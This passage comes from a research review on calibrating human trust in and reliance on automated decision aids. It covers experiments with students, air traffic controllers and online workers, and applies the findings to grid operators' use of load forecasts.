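An aid that is right most of the time gives people far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, so trusting the aid too much may not have been the students' main problem. The table below treats the two figures as ordinary error rates and, for simplicity, applies them to all three aids over 200 slides.

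| Aid's accuracy | Student errors when the aid is wrong | Student errors when the aid is right | Student errors in total | Errors of the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the best aid, most of the students' errors would come from overruling it when it was right, and they would do better to accept every answer. Yet a student who did so would score 1.00 for over-reliance and 0 for under-reliance, which looks like the worst possible misuse. Any aid that influences people will push their over-reliance score above their under-reliance score, unless its errors fall on unusually easy slides. The students' scores of 0.27 and 0.13 therefore show that the aid swayed them, but to decide whether they relied on it too much, one also has to know how often they would have erred without it.

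Dzindolet and colleagues set a better standard by defining misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would give a better result. By this standard, an operator who accepts a forecast that proves wrong has not misused it if their own estimate would have been worse.

### Seeing the aid's answer first

In the study above, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, just as operators see a forecast on their screens before they decide. In the team's experiments from 1999, students viewed each slide, answered, and rated their confidence before seeing the aid's decision. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made.

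Each student then chose to be paid for either their own answers or the aid's. The researchers would pick ten slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among students who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes, Knox and colleagues, 67 percent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

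Students seemed to rely on the aid too much when its answer came first and too little when it came second. Automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it, probably explains part of this. After a glimpse of less than a second, a student can let a red circle settle a doubt that would otherwise have taken some thought.

Answering first removes the shortcut, but it may also make the aid look worse than it is. Students know the aid is wrong when it answers "absent" and they plainly saw the soldier, but when they miss a well-hidden soldier themselves, they don't know it and may count the aid's correct "present" as an error. In one of the 1999 experiments, 23 percent of participants wrote that they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves.

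The two sets of experiments differ in more than the order, which weakens the comparison. The first measured reliance through about 200 separate answers, each of which could draw on both the student's glimpse and the aid. The second measured it through one all-or-nothing choice at the end. A student who would happily use the aid on a doubtful slide might not want to rely on it for all ten. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect, and a cleaner test would change only the order.

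An early answer can affect professionals too. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), cited in the same report, gave pilots a poor flight plan from an automated aid, and many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who saw no plan.

An instructor could use the difference by having trainees write down their own estimate of the evening peak before they open the forecast, which would show how much the forecast changes their estimates. It would also carry the risk seen in 1999, that people who have committed to an answer stick with it over a better one. Telling trainees the totals may not fix this, since the students who bet on themselves already knew them.

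### Later evidence on explanations

An explanation does not always win back trust after an error. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which participants watched several teams of soldiers and robots. The robot occasionally misunderstood an event and acted wrongly. It always gave reasons for its actions, and in some trials it also shared the logic behind its decisions. Participants' trust depended on the robot's reliability, whether or not it shared that logic.

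The explanations differed in content, which may account for the apparent contradiction with the Fort Sill result. The Fort Sill students learned why the aid might err in general, while the robot's audience heard the reasoning behind particular actions, some of them wrong. A good explanation of a bad decision may only confirm that the reasoning was bad. The robot's audience also rated robots they did not have to rely on.

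Like the Fort Sill experiments, other research has found that explanations make people more accepting. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* summarises an experiment by Ye and Johnson (1995), who showed professional auditors and accountants, all with more than six years' experience, an expert system's six conclusions about a hypothetical company. Their belief in the conclusions rose after they read an explanation. The experiment measured only belief, so it can't show whether the rise was justified, but it is evidence that the Fort Sill effect isn't limited to students.

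Explanations can also have the opposite effect, as the title of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) indicates. This should happen when an explanation lets people check the answer. If a switching assistant recommends opening a coupler because a line is at 105 percent of its limit, the operator can look at the meter on that line. The Fort Sill explanation did not allow such a check, because the slide was already gone.

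People can also learn how a tool works from a short lesson. In another experiment the review covers, Kulesza and colleagues (2012) gave some of 62 university students a 15-minute tutorial on how a music recommender chose songs. These students scored better than the others on a test of how to steer it, and neither group's understanding changed much over the next five days of use. In a 2015 experiment with 77 people, those who saw explanations of a text classifier understood how it worked about 50 percent better than those who did not.

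People learn more slowly from experience alone. Tullio and colleagues (2007) installed displays outside four managers' offices that estimated whether each manager could be interrupted, and followed the people who used them for six weeks. Feedback did not correct some of their mistaken ideas, such as the belief that the manager controlled the display. Only three came to realise that a statistical model produced the estimates. Operators who use a forecast for years may therefore know how it usually behaves and still be wrong about its inputs.

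Understanding a tool is different from relying on it well, and recent research has focused on reliance. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) treats debugging, in which people examine a system for faults, as a possible way to teach appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which cites the 2003 experiments, discusses how to measure appropriate reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) study over-reliance and premature distrust among cadets at the US Military Academy, the two errors that the Fort Sill team set out to measure.

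### Why more trust is not better calibration

Whether a rise in trust improves calibration depends on where trust started. In an invented example, one aid for the soldier task is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Students working alone are right 75 percent of the time, and they use an aid only if they think it is better than they are. After seeing both aids make mistakes, they believe each is right 65 percent of the time. An explanation then raises that belief to 85 percent for both.

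| | Good aid (90%) | Poor aid (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the explanation | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Trust after | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Gap between trust and reliability before | 25 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| Gap after | 5 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| Share of slides right before | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of slides right after | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Trust has risen by 20 points, and students have gone from never relying on the aid to always relying on it. Average calibration and performance are unchanged, because the students with the good aid gained as much as the others lost. If most aids in use are good, the explanation does more good than harm, which is an argument for giving it. But the benefit would be luck, because the explanation taught students nothing that would help them tell the two aids apart.

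Suppose a different lesson leaves students believing that the good aid is right 88 percent of the time and the poor one 62 percent. They use the good aid, getting 90 percent of slides right, and ignore the poor one, getting 75 percent right. Their average trust is 75 percent, lower than after the explanation. Ranking the lessons by how much trainees said they trusted their tools would therefore put the explanation first, though it is the worse lesson.

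An operator usually has one forecast rather than two aids, but the same arithmetic applies to the forecast's good and bad days. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), whose model Dzindolet and colleagues found especially promising, define trust as the perceived probability that a system is reliable in a given situation. By this definition, an operator's trust in a forecast should differ between a mild Tuesday and a record-cold Saturday, and an explanation that raises trust on both days makes the Saturday more dangerous.

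During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's forecasters attributed low load ahead of the cold front to the holiday. This plausible explanation was reassuring because it made the error look understood, but it was a poor guide to demand once the cold arrived.

To improve calibration, an explanation has to come with a sign that the operator can see. An operator who is told that the model has little data on extreme cold knows a reason for its errors. An operator who is told to expect a low forecast because tomorrow will be colder than anything in the model's data also knows when to doubt the forecast and in which direction. The students knew why the contrast detector might err, but they saw each slide for less than a second and could not tell which answers to doubt unless the cause was visible in the slide. Experiments in which people learn when an aid errs come closer to what operators need.

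### How far the result carries into a control room

The Fort Sill students could only go with the aid or with their own impression. An operator who doubts a wind forecast can also call the wind farm, and one who doubts a load forecast can look at the thermometer readings or keep more generation ready. Explaining why an aid errs might therefore help more in a control room, because the operator can act on the explanation by checking. An operator who knows that sensors freeze, for example, can look for a reading that has stopped changing.

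The stakes in the betting experiments were also small, since a student could win at most $5. If the student erred on 20 percent of slides and the aid on 10 percent, choosing the aid was worth an extra 50 cents on average, which is little to give up for the satisfaction of relying on one's own judgment. Operators have much stronger reasons to choose well. For them, a forecast that is too low is also more dangerous than one that is too high, whereas the students' two kinds of error counted the same.

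A more worrying difference is that a contrast detector's errors plausibly have one main cause, which a sentence can describe, while a load forecast can fail because of extreme cold, a new data centre or a dead weather station. Explaining one of these causes doesn't teach an operator about the others. If explanations raise trust generally, as they did at Fort Sill, a thorough lesson on cold weather could lead an operator to trust the forecast more on a mild morning when a data centre has just opened. Instructors could check for this by testing operators on a failure that the lesson did not cover.

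Students also saw the aid fail often. An aid that is 90 percent accurate makes about 20 errors over 200 slides, enough for students to get some idea of how reliable it is. An operator may see a forecast fail badly once in several winters, and that one memorable failure could produce the same distrust on much less evidence.

Research in a setting closer to a control room suggests that trust and reliance may not change together. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, which they could run by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely changed how they ran a subsystem during a session, even after a failure, and they differed strongly in whether they preferred manual or automatic control. If grid operators behave the same way, a lesson could change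 what they believe about a forecast without changing how they use it.

An experiment modeled on *Leading the Convoy* could test whether certified operators would respond as the students did. That study compares 126 undergraduates with 29 members of special operations forces on one task, choosing a convoy's route when a human adviser and an automated tool disagree. A version for the grid could give students and operators the same simulated shifts, with a load forecast that is good on some days and badly wrong on others. Half of each group would first hear why the forecast makes mistakes. The researchers would record how much generation each person commits, separately for the good days and the bad ones, and compare it with what people commit without any forecast. The Fort Sill effect would have carried over if the explanation brought decisions closer to the actual load on the good days and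 further from it on the bad ones.

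## Teaching when an aid errs: experiments on conditional reliability

Dzindolet and colleagues found that the Fort Sill students trusted the contrast detector more once they knew why it might err, but the students could not tell which of its answers to doubt. Other researchers have taught people when an aid errs, usually by naming a situation in which its reliability drops. The evidence closest to grid operation comes from air traffic control, where staff also work to deadlines with tools that depend on uncertain forecasts.

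### Trust as a separate estimate for each situation

The 1998 definition of trust by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman can be written, for a situation s, as

trust(s) = estimated P(aid is right | s)

where the bar means "given". The estimate leads to a rule for reliance, which is to use the aid when trust(s) is higher than one's own chance of being right in s. It follows that a course should teach several estimates, along with the signs that tell the situations apart, and not one general level of confidence.

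In an invented example, an aid is right 98 percent of the time in normal conditions and 50 percent of the time in storms, and one decision in six falls in a storm. A person working alone is right 80 percent of the time in both. Over 600 decisions, these are the numbers of correct answers:

| What the person does | Normal (500 decisions) | Storms (100 decisions) | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
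| Never relies on the aid | 400 | 80 | 480 | 80% |
| Always relies on it | 490 | 50 | 540 | 90% |
| Relies on it only in normal conditions | 490 | 80 | 570 | 95% |

A person who knows only that the aid is right 90 percent of the time will sensibly rely on it every time and make 60 errors. Knowing the two separate figures cuts that to 30 errors without any improvement in the aid.

The rule depends on how accurate the aid and the person each are, so an instructor has to teach both. If storms also cut the person's accuracy to 45 percent, the right choice would be to follow the aid even in a storm. Grid operators may well face this in record cold, when a poor load forecast can still be better than their own guess.

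Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on the subject, take the term "resolution" from Cohen and colleagues for how precisely a person's trust separates different levels of an aid's capability. When resolution is low, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. They add that trust can be specific to one function of a system, or to the conditions of the moment. Someone can have the right average trust and no resolution at all, as trainee A does here:

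| Trainee | Trust in normal conditions | Trust in storms | Average trust | Uses the aid in storms? | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | Yes | 90% |
| B | 91% | 85% | 90% | Yes | 90% |
| C | 93% | 75% | 90% | No | 95% |
| D | 98% | 50% | 90% | No | 95% |

All four know that they are right 80 percent of the time on their own. B has learned something about storms, but too little to change any decision. C overrates the aid in storms by 25 points and still does as well as D, because C's trust only has to fall below 80 percent to change C's decisions. A trust questionnaire would therefore show a difference between A and B that does not affect their work.

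Trainees' ability to state when an aid errs is a separate outcome from their trust in it and their reliance on it. A trainee may write down the rule about storms correctly, rate the aid lower in storms, and still accept its answer during a storm on a busy afternoon. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which lack of time or the effort involved can stop people from acting on what they think.

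General attitudes also predict behaviour poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. They also report that some people's trust changes substantially as an aid's capability changes, while other people's hardly changes. An instructor therefore needs to look at each trainee's decisions in both kinds of situation, since a class average could hide several people like A.

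### What people do with a percentage

Giving operators an aid's reliability figures is one way to teach conditional reliability, but people can misuse them. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 2002 laboratory study by Wiegmann. Some participants agreed with an automated aid about as often as they were told it was right, so if they heard 80 percent, they agreed with it about 80 percent of the time.

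That is a losing strategy unless they know which answers to reject. In a yes-or-no task, someone who rejects a random 20 percent of the answers will be right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

whereas accepting every answer gives 0.80. For this reason Woroch and colleagues described reliability to their own participants in words. A separate figure for each situation might do less harm than one overall figure, because it at least tells people where to concentrate their doubts. An instructor can also avoid the problem by teaching the action, for example "in a storm, make your own estimate first".

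An overall figure also cannot help with any particular case. A live display of the aid's confidence is a possible alternative to teaching, and *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* tested one on instructor pilots.

### Warning controllers about a conflict detector

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had air traffic controllers use an automated tool to help them look for conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group of controllers had a little training, in which they heard that the tool would be less reliable in those scenarios.

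The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but they performed no better overall than the untrained group. One possible reason is that their trust did not fall far enough to change many decisions, as with trainee B above.

The training did change the kind of mistakes controllers made. Trained controllers were more likely to report conflicts, both real and false. Researchers call this a shift in bias, because people become readier to say "yes" without getting better at telling the two cases apart. The shift can still be useful, since a missed conflict may end in a collision, while a false one usually leads to an unnecessary turn. Grid operators face a similar imbalance between committing too little generation and too much. A course that only made operators readier to add reserves might improve safety, but they would also add reserves on many days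 when the forecast was fine.

The trained controllers also reported being more likely in general to accept the tool's judgments without question. Masalonis considers this mostly appropriate, because the tool was usually right. This resembles the Fort Sill result, where learning about a weakness also made people more accepting overall.

Trust and acceptance were related only in the untrained group, so asking the trained controllers how much they trusted the tool would not have shown which of them accepted its answers without question.

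### Rerouting aircraft under time pressure

Woroch and colleagues, including Masalonis, later tested a similar lesson at two levels of workload. Their 16 participants worked at an FAA research centre and had no experience of managing traffic flows. Each completed ten scenarios in which severe weather had closed the planned route of five aircraft. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose a new route for every aircraft from the six still open. A route's score depended on its weather, its congestion and the delay it would cause.

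In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. With a single recommendation, the reliable version of the tool picked the best route for four of the five aircraft and the second-best for the other. The unreliable version always picked the second- or third-best route. Participants could look up any other route, but each lookup took three seconds. At the same time, they had to report crowded sectors of airspace and sort incoming messages. Each of these side tasks needed four responses in low-workload scenarios and ten in high-workload scenarios.

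The researchers told everyone that the tool's reliability would vary between scenarios. Half the participants also saw three slides on how to tell when it would be reliable, and kept a printed card with the rule. One algorithm, developed with staff who handled United's eastbound flights, did better on those flights, and another did better on JetBlue's westbound flights. Each algorithm was unreliable on the other airline's flights. The screen showed the algorithm and the direction of flight before each scenario, so the untrained group saw the same information but did not know what it meant.

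The lesson combined a reason with a sign, which the Fort Sill explanation did not do. Its effect depended on workload:

| Condition | Trained against untrained group |
|---|---|
| No tool | No difference (p = 0.942) |
| Tool, low workload | No difference (p = 0.703) |
| Tool, high workload | Trained group scored higher (p = 0.010) |
| All scenarios with the tool | Difference not significant (p = 0.089) |

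A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the training did nothing, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant. The equal scores without the tool suggest the groups were equally able to begin with.

The time available probably explains the pattern. Looking up all six open routes for all five aircraft would take 90 of the 240 seconds. With few interruptions, participants could check enough alternatives to notice a poor recommendation themselves, so the lesson added little. With many interruptions, they had to decide where checking was worthwhile. The trained group doesn't seem to have gained by neglecting the side tasks, because accuracy on these was above 90 percent and did not differ between the groups.

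It is less clear that the training worked by helping people avoid bad recommendations. If it had, the trained group's advantage should have been larger when the tool was unreliable. The researchers found no significant sign of this in the scores, though with 16 participants they could easily have missed a real difference. The training may have helped just as much by letting people accept good recommendations quickly.

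Participants' ratings of their own reliance are consistent with the lesson having improved resolution. On a ten-point scale, they rated their reliance on the tool at an average of 4.11 when it was unreliable and 6.48 when it was reliable, and the gap was wider in the trained group. The untrained group also relied more on the better recommendations, since they could see the details of each recommended route and got feedback on every choice after each scenario.

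The gains were modest. The average scores that Woroch and colleagues plot all lie between about 3,950 and 4,300 points, so the best condition scored less than a tenth higher than the worst. This is partly because the tool's bad recommendations were only mediocre. When a load forecast misses by 7 percent in record cold, the operator has more to gain from knowing in advance.

The session took about two and a half hours, including training, so the scores measure only how people use a rule they have just learned. An operator may hear about cold-weather errors in October and need the rule in January, or three winters later. The printed card may be an inexpensive remedy, because an operator who has the rule on the desk doesn't have to remember it.

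Woroch and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with traffic managers of differing experience, who may use such tools differently from novices. Woroch and Zingale (2019) next compared training methods in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*. The FAA also recommends letting trainees set their own pace, giving them specific feedback and demonstrating a tool's benefits, because users may abandon a tool that makes a bad first impression. This complicates a course about failures, since operators who first see a tool's worst forecast may ignore its later ones. It therefore makes sense to start with ordinary days on which the tool forecasts well.

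### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with the help of a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm, while the others were told only that failures might occur.

Those who had experienced the missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because no alarm sounded. The experience did not change how much they checked the system's diagnoses or reduce errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice.

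The trainees' narrow reaction was reasonable, since someone who has seen only the alarms fail has no particular reason to doubt the diagnoses. In Lee and See's terms, their distrust was specific to one function. An instructor therefore can't count on one dramatic failure to make operators careful in general. Replaying FirstEnergy's alarm failure of August 2003 might teach trainees to test an alarm system that has gone quiet, but it probably wouldn't teach them to question a wind forecast based on a frozen sensor.

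The experiment doesn't show that experience is better than a good rule, because the comparison group heard only that failures might occur. That warning doesn't tell operators when to expect a failure, so they can do little with it except be slightly more wary all the time. A fairer test would compare experience with a specific warning, such as "the alarm tends to miss slow leaks".

### Recognising the situation in time

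Participants in the FAA experiment saw the algorithm and the direction of flight before each scenario, and they could read on the card what the combination meant. Operators in a control room are not told which situation they are in, so they have to recognise it before they can apply the rule.

In the example of the aid that fails in storms, let h be the share of storm decisions in which the operator recognises the storm in time, and let f be the share of normal decisions that the operator mistakes for storms. The operator uses the aid except when they think there is a storm. Each storm they recognise raises their chance of being right from 50 to 80 percent, and each false storm lowers it from 98 to 80. Since storms are one case in six,

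share right = 0.90 + (1/6 × 0.30)h − (5/6 × 0.18)f = 0.90 + 0.05h − 0.15f

| Storms recognised in time (h) | Normal cases mistaken for storms (f) | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 20% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 88.5% |

The rule helps only if h is more than three times f. An operator who catches 60 percent of storms (h = 0.6) but mistakes 30 percent of normal cases for storms (f = 0.3) would do better to always follow the aid.

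Mistaking normal conditions for a storm matters even more when storms are rare. If one decision in 100 falls in a storm, the share of storms an operator recognizes (h) has to be about 59 times the share of normal cases the operator mistakes for storms (f). Even an operator who never misses a storm must then mistake fewer than 2 percent of normal cases for one. If an error in a storm does 20 times as much harm as one in normal conditions, the required ratio falls to about three. Still, a vague sign such as "unusually cold" would come up many times each winter and lead operators to override a good forecast. Operators can check "colder than any day in the model's training data" by comparing two numbers, and they will rarely see this sign by mistake.

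Simulators can hide this problem. Instructors will include many storms to give trainees practice, perhaps in half of the cases. Take a trainee who recognises 90 percent of storms and mistakes 40 percent of normal cases for storms. In the simulator this trainee is right 84 percent of the time, against 74 percent for someone who always follows the aid, and seems to have learned the lesson well. At work, where storms are one case in six, the same trainee is right 88.5 percent of the time, worse than the 90 percent they would get by always following the aid. Half of the aided scenarios in the FAA experiment were unreliable, far more than an operator would meet with a good forecast. Instructors should therefore count the times trainees doubt the aid on normal days and run some shifts in which nothing goes wrong.

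An operator also has to recognise the condition in time to act on it. One who realises at noon that today's cold is unprecedented may be too late to start a slow unit needed that evening. This counts as a miss in h, even if the operator can explain the rule perfectly afterwards. A taught rule therefore suits record cold better than a changed relationship, which operators can detect only from a run of errors.

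Plenty of time doesn't help if nothing prompts people to look. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Where people look is therefore worth recording, as the title of Bagheri and Jamieson's *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004) suggests.

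In a grid simulator, an instructor could log which displays a trainee opens before accepting a load forecast on a day of record cold. A trainee who never opened the temperature forecast needs a habit of checking it, or an alert. One who opened it and saw nothing odd needs to know the coldest temperature in the training data. If a trainee saw that the cold was a record, knew the rule and accepted the load forecast anyway, more teaching about the model is unlikely to help, and the instructor should ask what else was happening at the desk. Based on the FAA experiment, the exercise should simulate a busy shift, because trainees may do well on a quiet one without having learned anything.

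## Teaching people the weak regions of a machine-learning model

The FAA researchers could print a rule for their routing tool on a card because they knew where the tool was weak. The makers of a machine-learning tool often don't know this. An engineer who writes an alarm rule by hand, such as "sound when a line passes 95 percent of its limit", knows which cases it will miss. A fitted model has no such rule to read. Some of its errors may cluster in situations nobody would think to name, such as moderate south-westerly winds on the morning after rain, and others may not cluster at all.

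Before an instructor can teach such a model's weaknesses, someone has to find them and describe them in words an operator can use at the desk. Researchers have tested ways of doing both, mostly with paid online workers.

### Simple and complicated error boundaries

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. For an input x and the model's answer h(x), it is a function:

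f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is the correct answer for x, and false otherwise

A person who knew the boundary f would know exactly when to override the model. The boundary is simple if a few conditions describe it, and clean if those conditions separate every error from every correct answer. In the previous section's example, storms were a simple boundary but not a clean one, because the aid was still right half the time during storms.

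The researchers tested both properties in a game. Workers watched objects on a production line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that computed the correct answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

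In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to override it on small red circles but then trusted it on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before realising that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors fell into two groups, such as "red squares and small circles", and when each object had more visible features.

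Workers also learned, though more slowly, when Marvin was always right outside the named group and wrong 70 or 85 percent of the time inside it. They hardly learned when Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of objects inside the group and 15 percent outside it. The share choosing the better action stayed near 50 percent.

The payments may explain part of that failure. Outside the group, accepting Marvin's advice earned on average

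0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

against nothing for the button, so workers gave up little by ignoring Marvin altogether. The researchers had 25 workers in each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, which probably makes the boundaries look easier to learn than they were. A load or wind forecast resembles the hardest version, since it misses by something on ordinary days too.

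Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing the error boundary when choosing between models. A grid company might do better with a forecast whose errors fall mainly in record cold than with a slightly more accurate one whose errors are scattered.

### Asking people to find the pattern themselves

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried teaching with chosen examples. Workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or pressed a button to let an AI answer. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

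Fifty workers went through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two similar questions that marked the edges of the topic, and the topic's most typical words. They then wrote a rule for when to use the AI. Their rules stayed on the screen during a test of 15 questions. Another 50 workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below measure, out of 100, how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct answer.

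| Workers | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons, saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Lessons | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Lessons, wrote correct rules (25 people) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Lessons, wrote wrong rules (25 people) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

The lessons gave no overall gain, though the other workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The AI alone would have scored 46.7, and the taught workers left it questions on which it did only slightly better than that. Even those who wrote correct rules often failed to follow them. The lessons seem to have helped people see when to answer for themselves, but not when to leave a question to the AI.

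The nine-point gap between workers with correct and incorrect rules is weaker evidence than it looks because workers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Careful readers would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

The experiment's most useful result for an instructor is that only half the taught workers found the pattern. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. Of another 50 workers, whose lessons used a different method of choosing and explaining examples, only 14 found the pattern.

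### Finding and describing the groups by computer

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find and describe the groups. They first collected cases that the AI was not trained on, since it would look too accurate on its training data. For each case they recorded the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether people used the AI's answer when they had it. The best choice in each case is to use the AI if its error is smaller than the person's, and to ignore it otherwise.

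Another fitted model then turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. A group, or region, consists of all the cases within a certain distance of a central point:

‖w ∘ (eᵢ − c)‖ < γ

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for case i together with the AI's answer, c is the centre and γ is the radius. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists number by number, and the weights w let a region ignore features that don't matter.

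The software searches for the centre, radius, weights and instruction ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") that give the largest gain, summed over the cases in the region:

gain = Σ (error from what people do now − error from following the instruction)

Under this formula, a region where the AI often errs offers no gain if people already override it there, while a region where the AI is right but people ignore it may offer a lot. The software adds regions one at a time. In one set of tests, each region had to hold between 1 and 20 percent of the cases, and the same choice had to be best in at least 80 percent of the region's cases.

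Next, a language model reads short descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and drafts a summary. The software finds the outside case that fits the draft best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new draft. For one region of road images, the first draft mentioned highways at night but left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The software then found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and later drafts also described the traffic.

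Finally, people learn the regions. They first read a card showing the AI's average accuracy, the average person's accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on a few kinds of case. For each region, they try one case, find out whether they and the AI were right, and see the region's description, the instruction and a gallery of similar cases. They then repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Finding the regions is the weakest step. The researchers planted known regions in simulated data and measured how well the software recovered them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Rival methods were mostly no better. A rule can still be useful if its region only partly overlaps the true one, but an instructor should treat a computed description as a suggestion to check.

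### What the lessons achieved

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, while the AI showed its answer, a box around the light and a confidence score. Each condition had 50 people, who judged 20 images each. In the other, people answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5, which added a one-sentence explanation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

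| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons, with advice on each case | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| No lessons, with advice on each case | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4 | – |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in every 20 images (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). After the lessons, people used the AI's answer more often and took about two seconds less per image.

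It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. The group that practised on cases from another method's regions, with feedback but no descriptions, scored 80.4. That is 2.2 points below the group given full lessons, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. The full-lesson group scored significantly higher than the untaught group and the practice group did not, but this doesn't establish that full lessons work better than practice with feedback.

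The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was about 20 points better than people working alone, and because it often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, so people could already see when to doubt it. Showing advice on each question to people who hadn't had the lessons seemed to lower their accuracy by about five points (p = 0.101 after correction), and they took six seconds longer per question.

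A grid forecast is probably more like the exam questions than the traffic lights, because it is usually far better than an operator's unaided guess. Teaching operators its weak regions may therefore add little to average accuracy. The reason to teach these regions is the few hours when the forecast is worse than the operator or when an error is expensive.

### Telling people where a model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested what people do with a good description of a model's weak groups, skipping the search for those groups. Their 225 online workers each labelled 30 items, judging whether hotel reviews were fake, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some had no AI, some saw its answers, and some also saw notes on certain items, such as a note that the model was 20 percent accurate on items of that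 type.

The researchers set the AI's answers in advance. It was right on 95 percent of 20 ordinary items, 40 percent of the five items in one weak group, and 20 percent of the five in another. Workers were told that it was 90 percent accurate, although it was right on only 73 percent of these 30 items.

Workers with the notes were more accurate than workers without any AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people scored about 90 percent unaided. Workers with the notes were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than workers who saw the AI's answers without notes. The two groups also did not differ in how much they said they trusted the AI.

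The weak groups explain some of this. One was reviews with more than three exclamation marks, on which the AI was right one time in five. Since a review is either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's answer would have been right four times in five. Workers with the note did no better on these reviews than workers without it. With about 25 people per condition and five such reviews each, the test could have missed a modest improvement, but it should have shown a difference if workers with the note had reversed the AI's answer every time.

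Notes did help on two similar woodpecker species. Workers who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than workers without AI, but those who also saw the note did not. People could tell the birds apart once they knew to look, whereas they couldn't tell from a review whether its author had stayed at the hotel. A warning about a wind forecast is therefore most useful to an operator when it comes with something to check, such as the output of the farms upwind.

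He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, also found that people who understand a system's accuracy better do not necessarily rely on it better. This is another reason to judge trainees by their decisions.

### When the inputs move away from the training data

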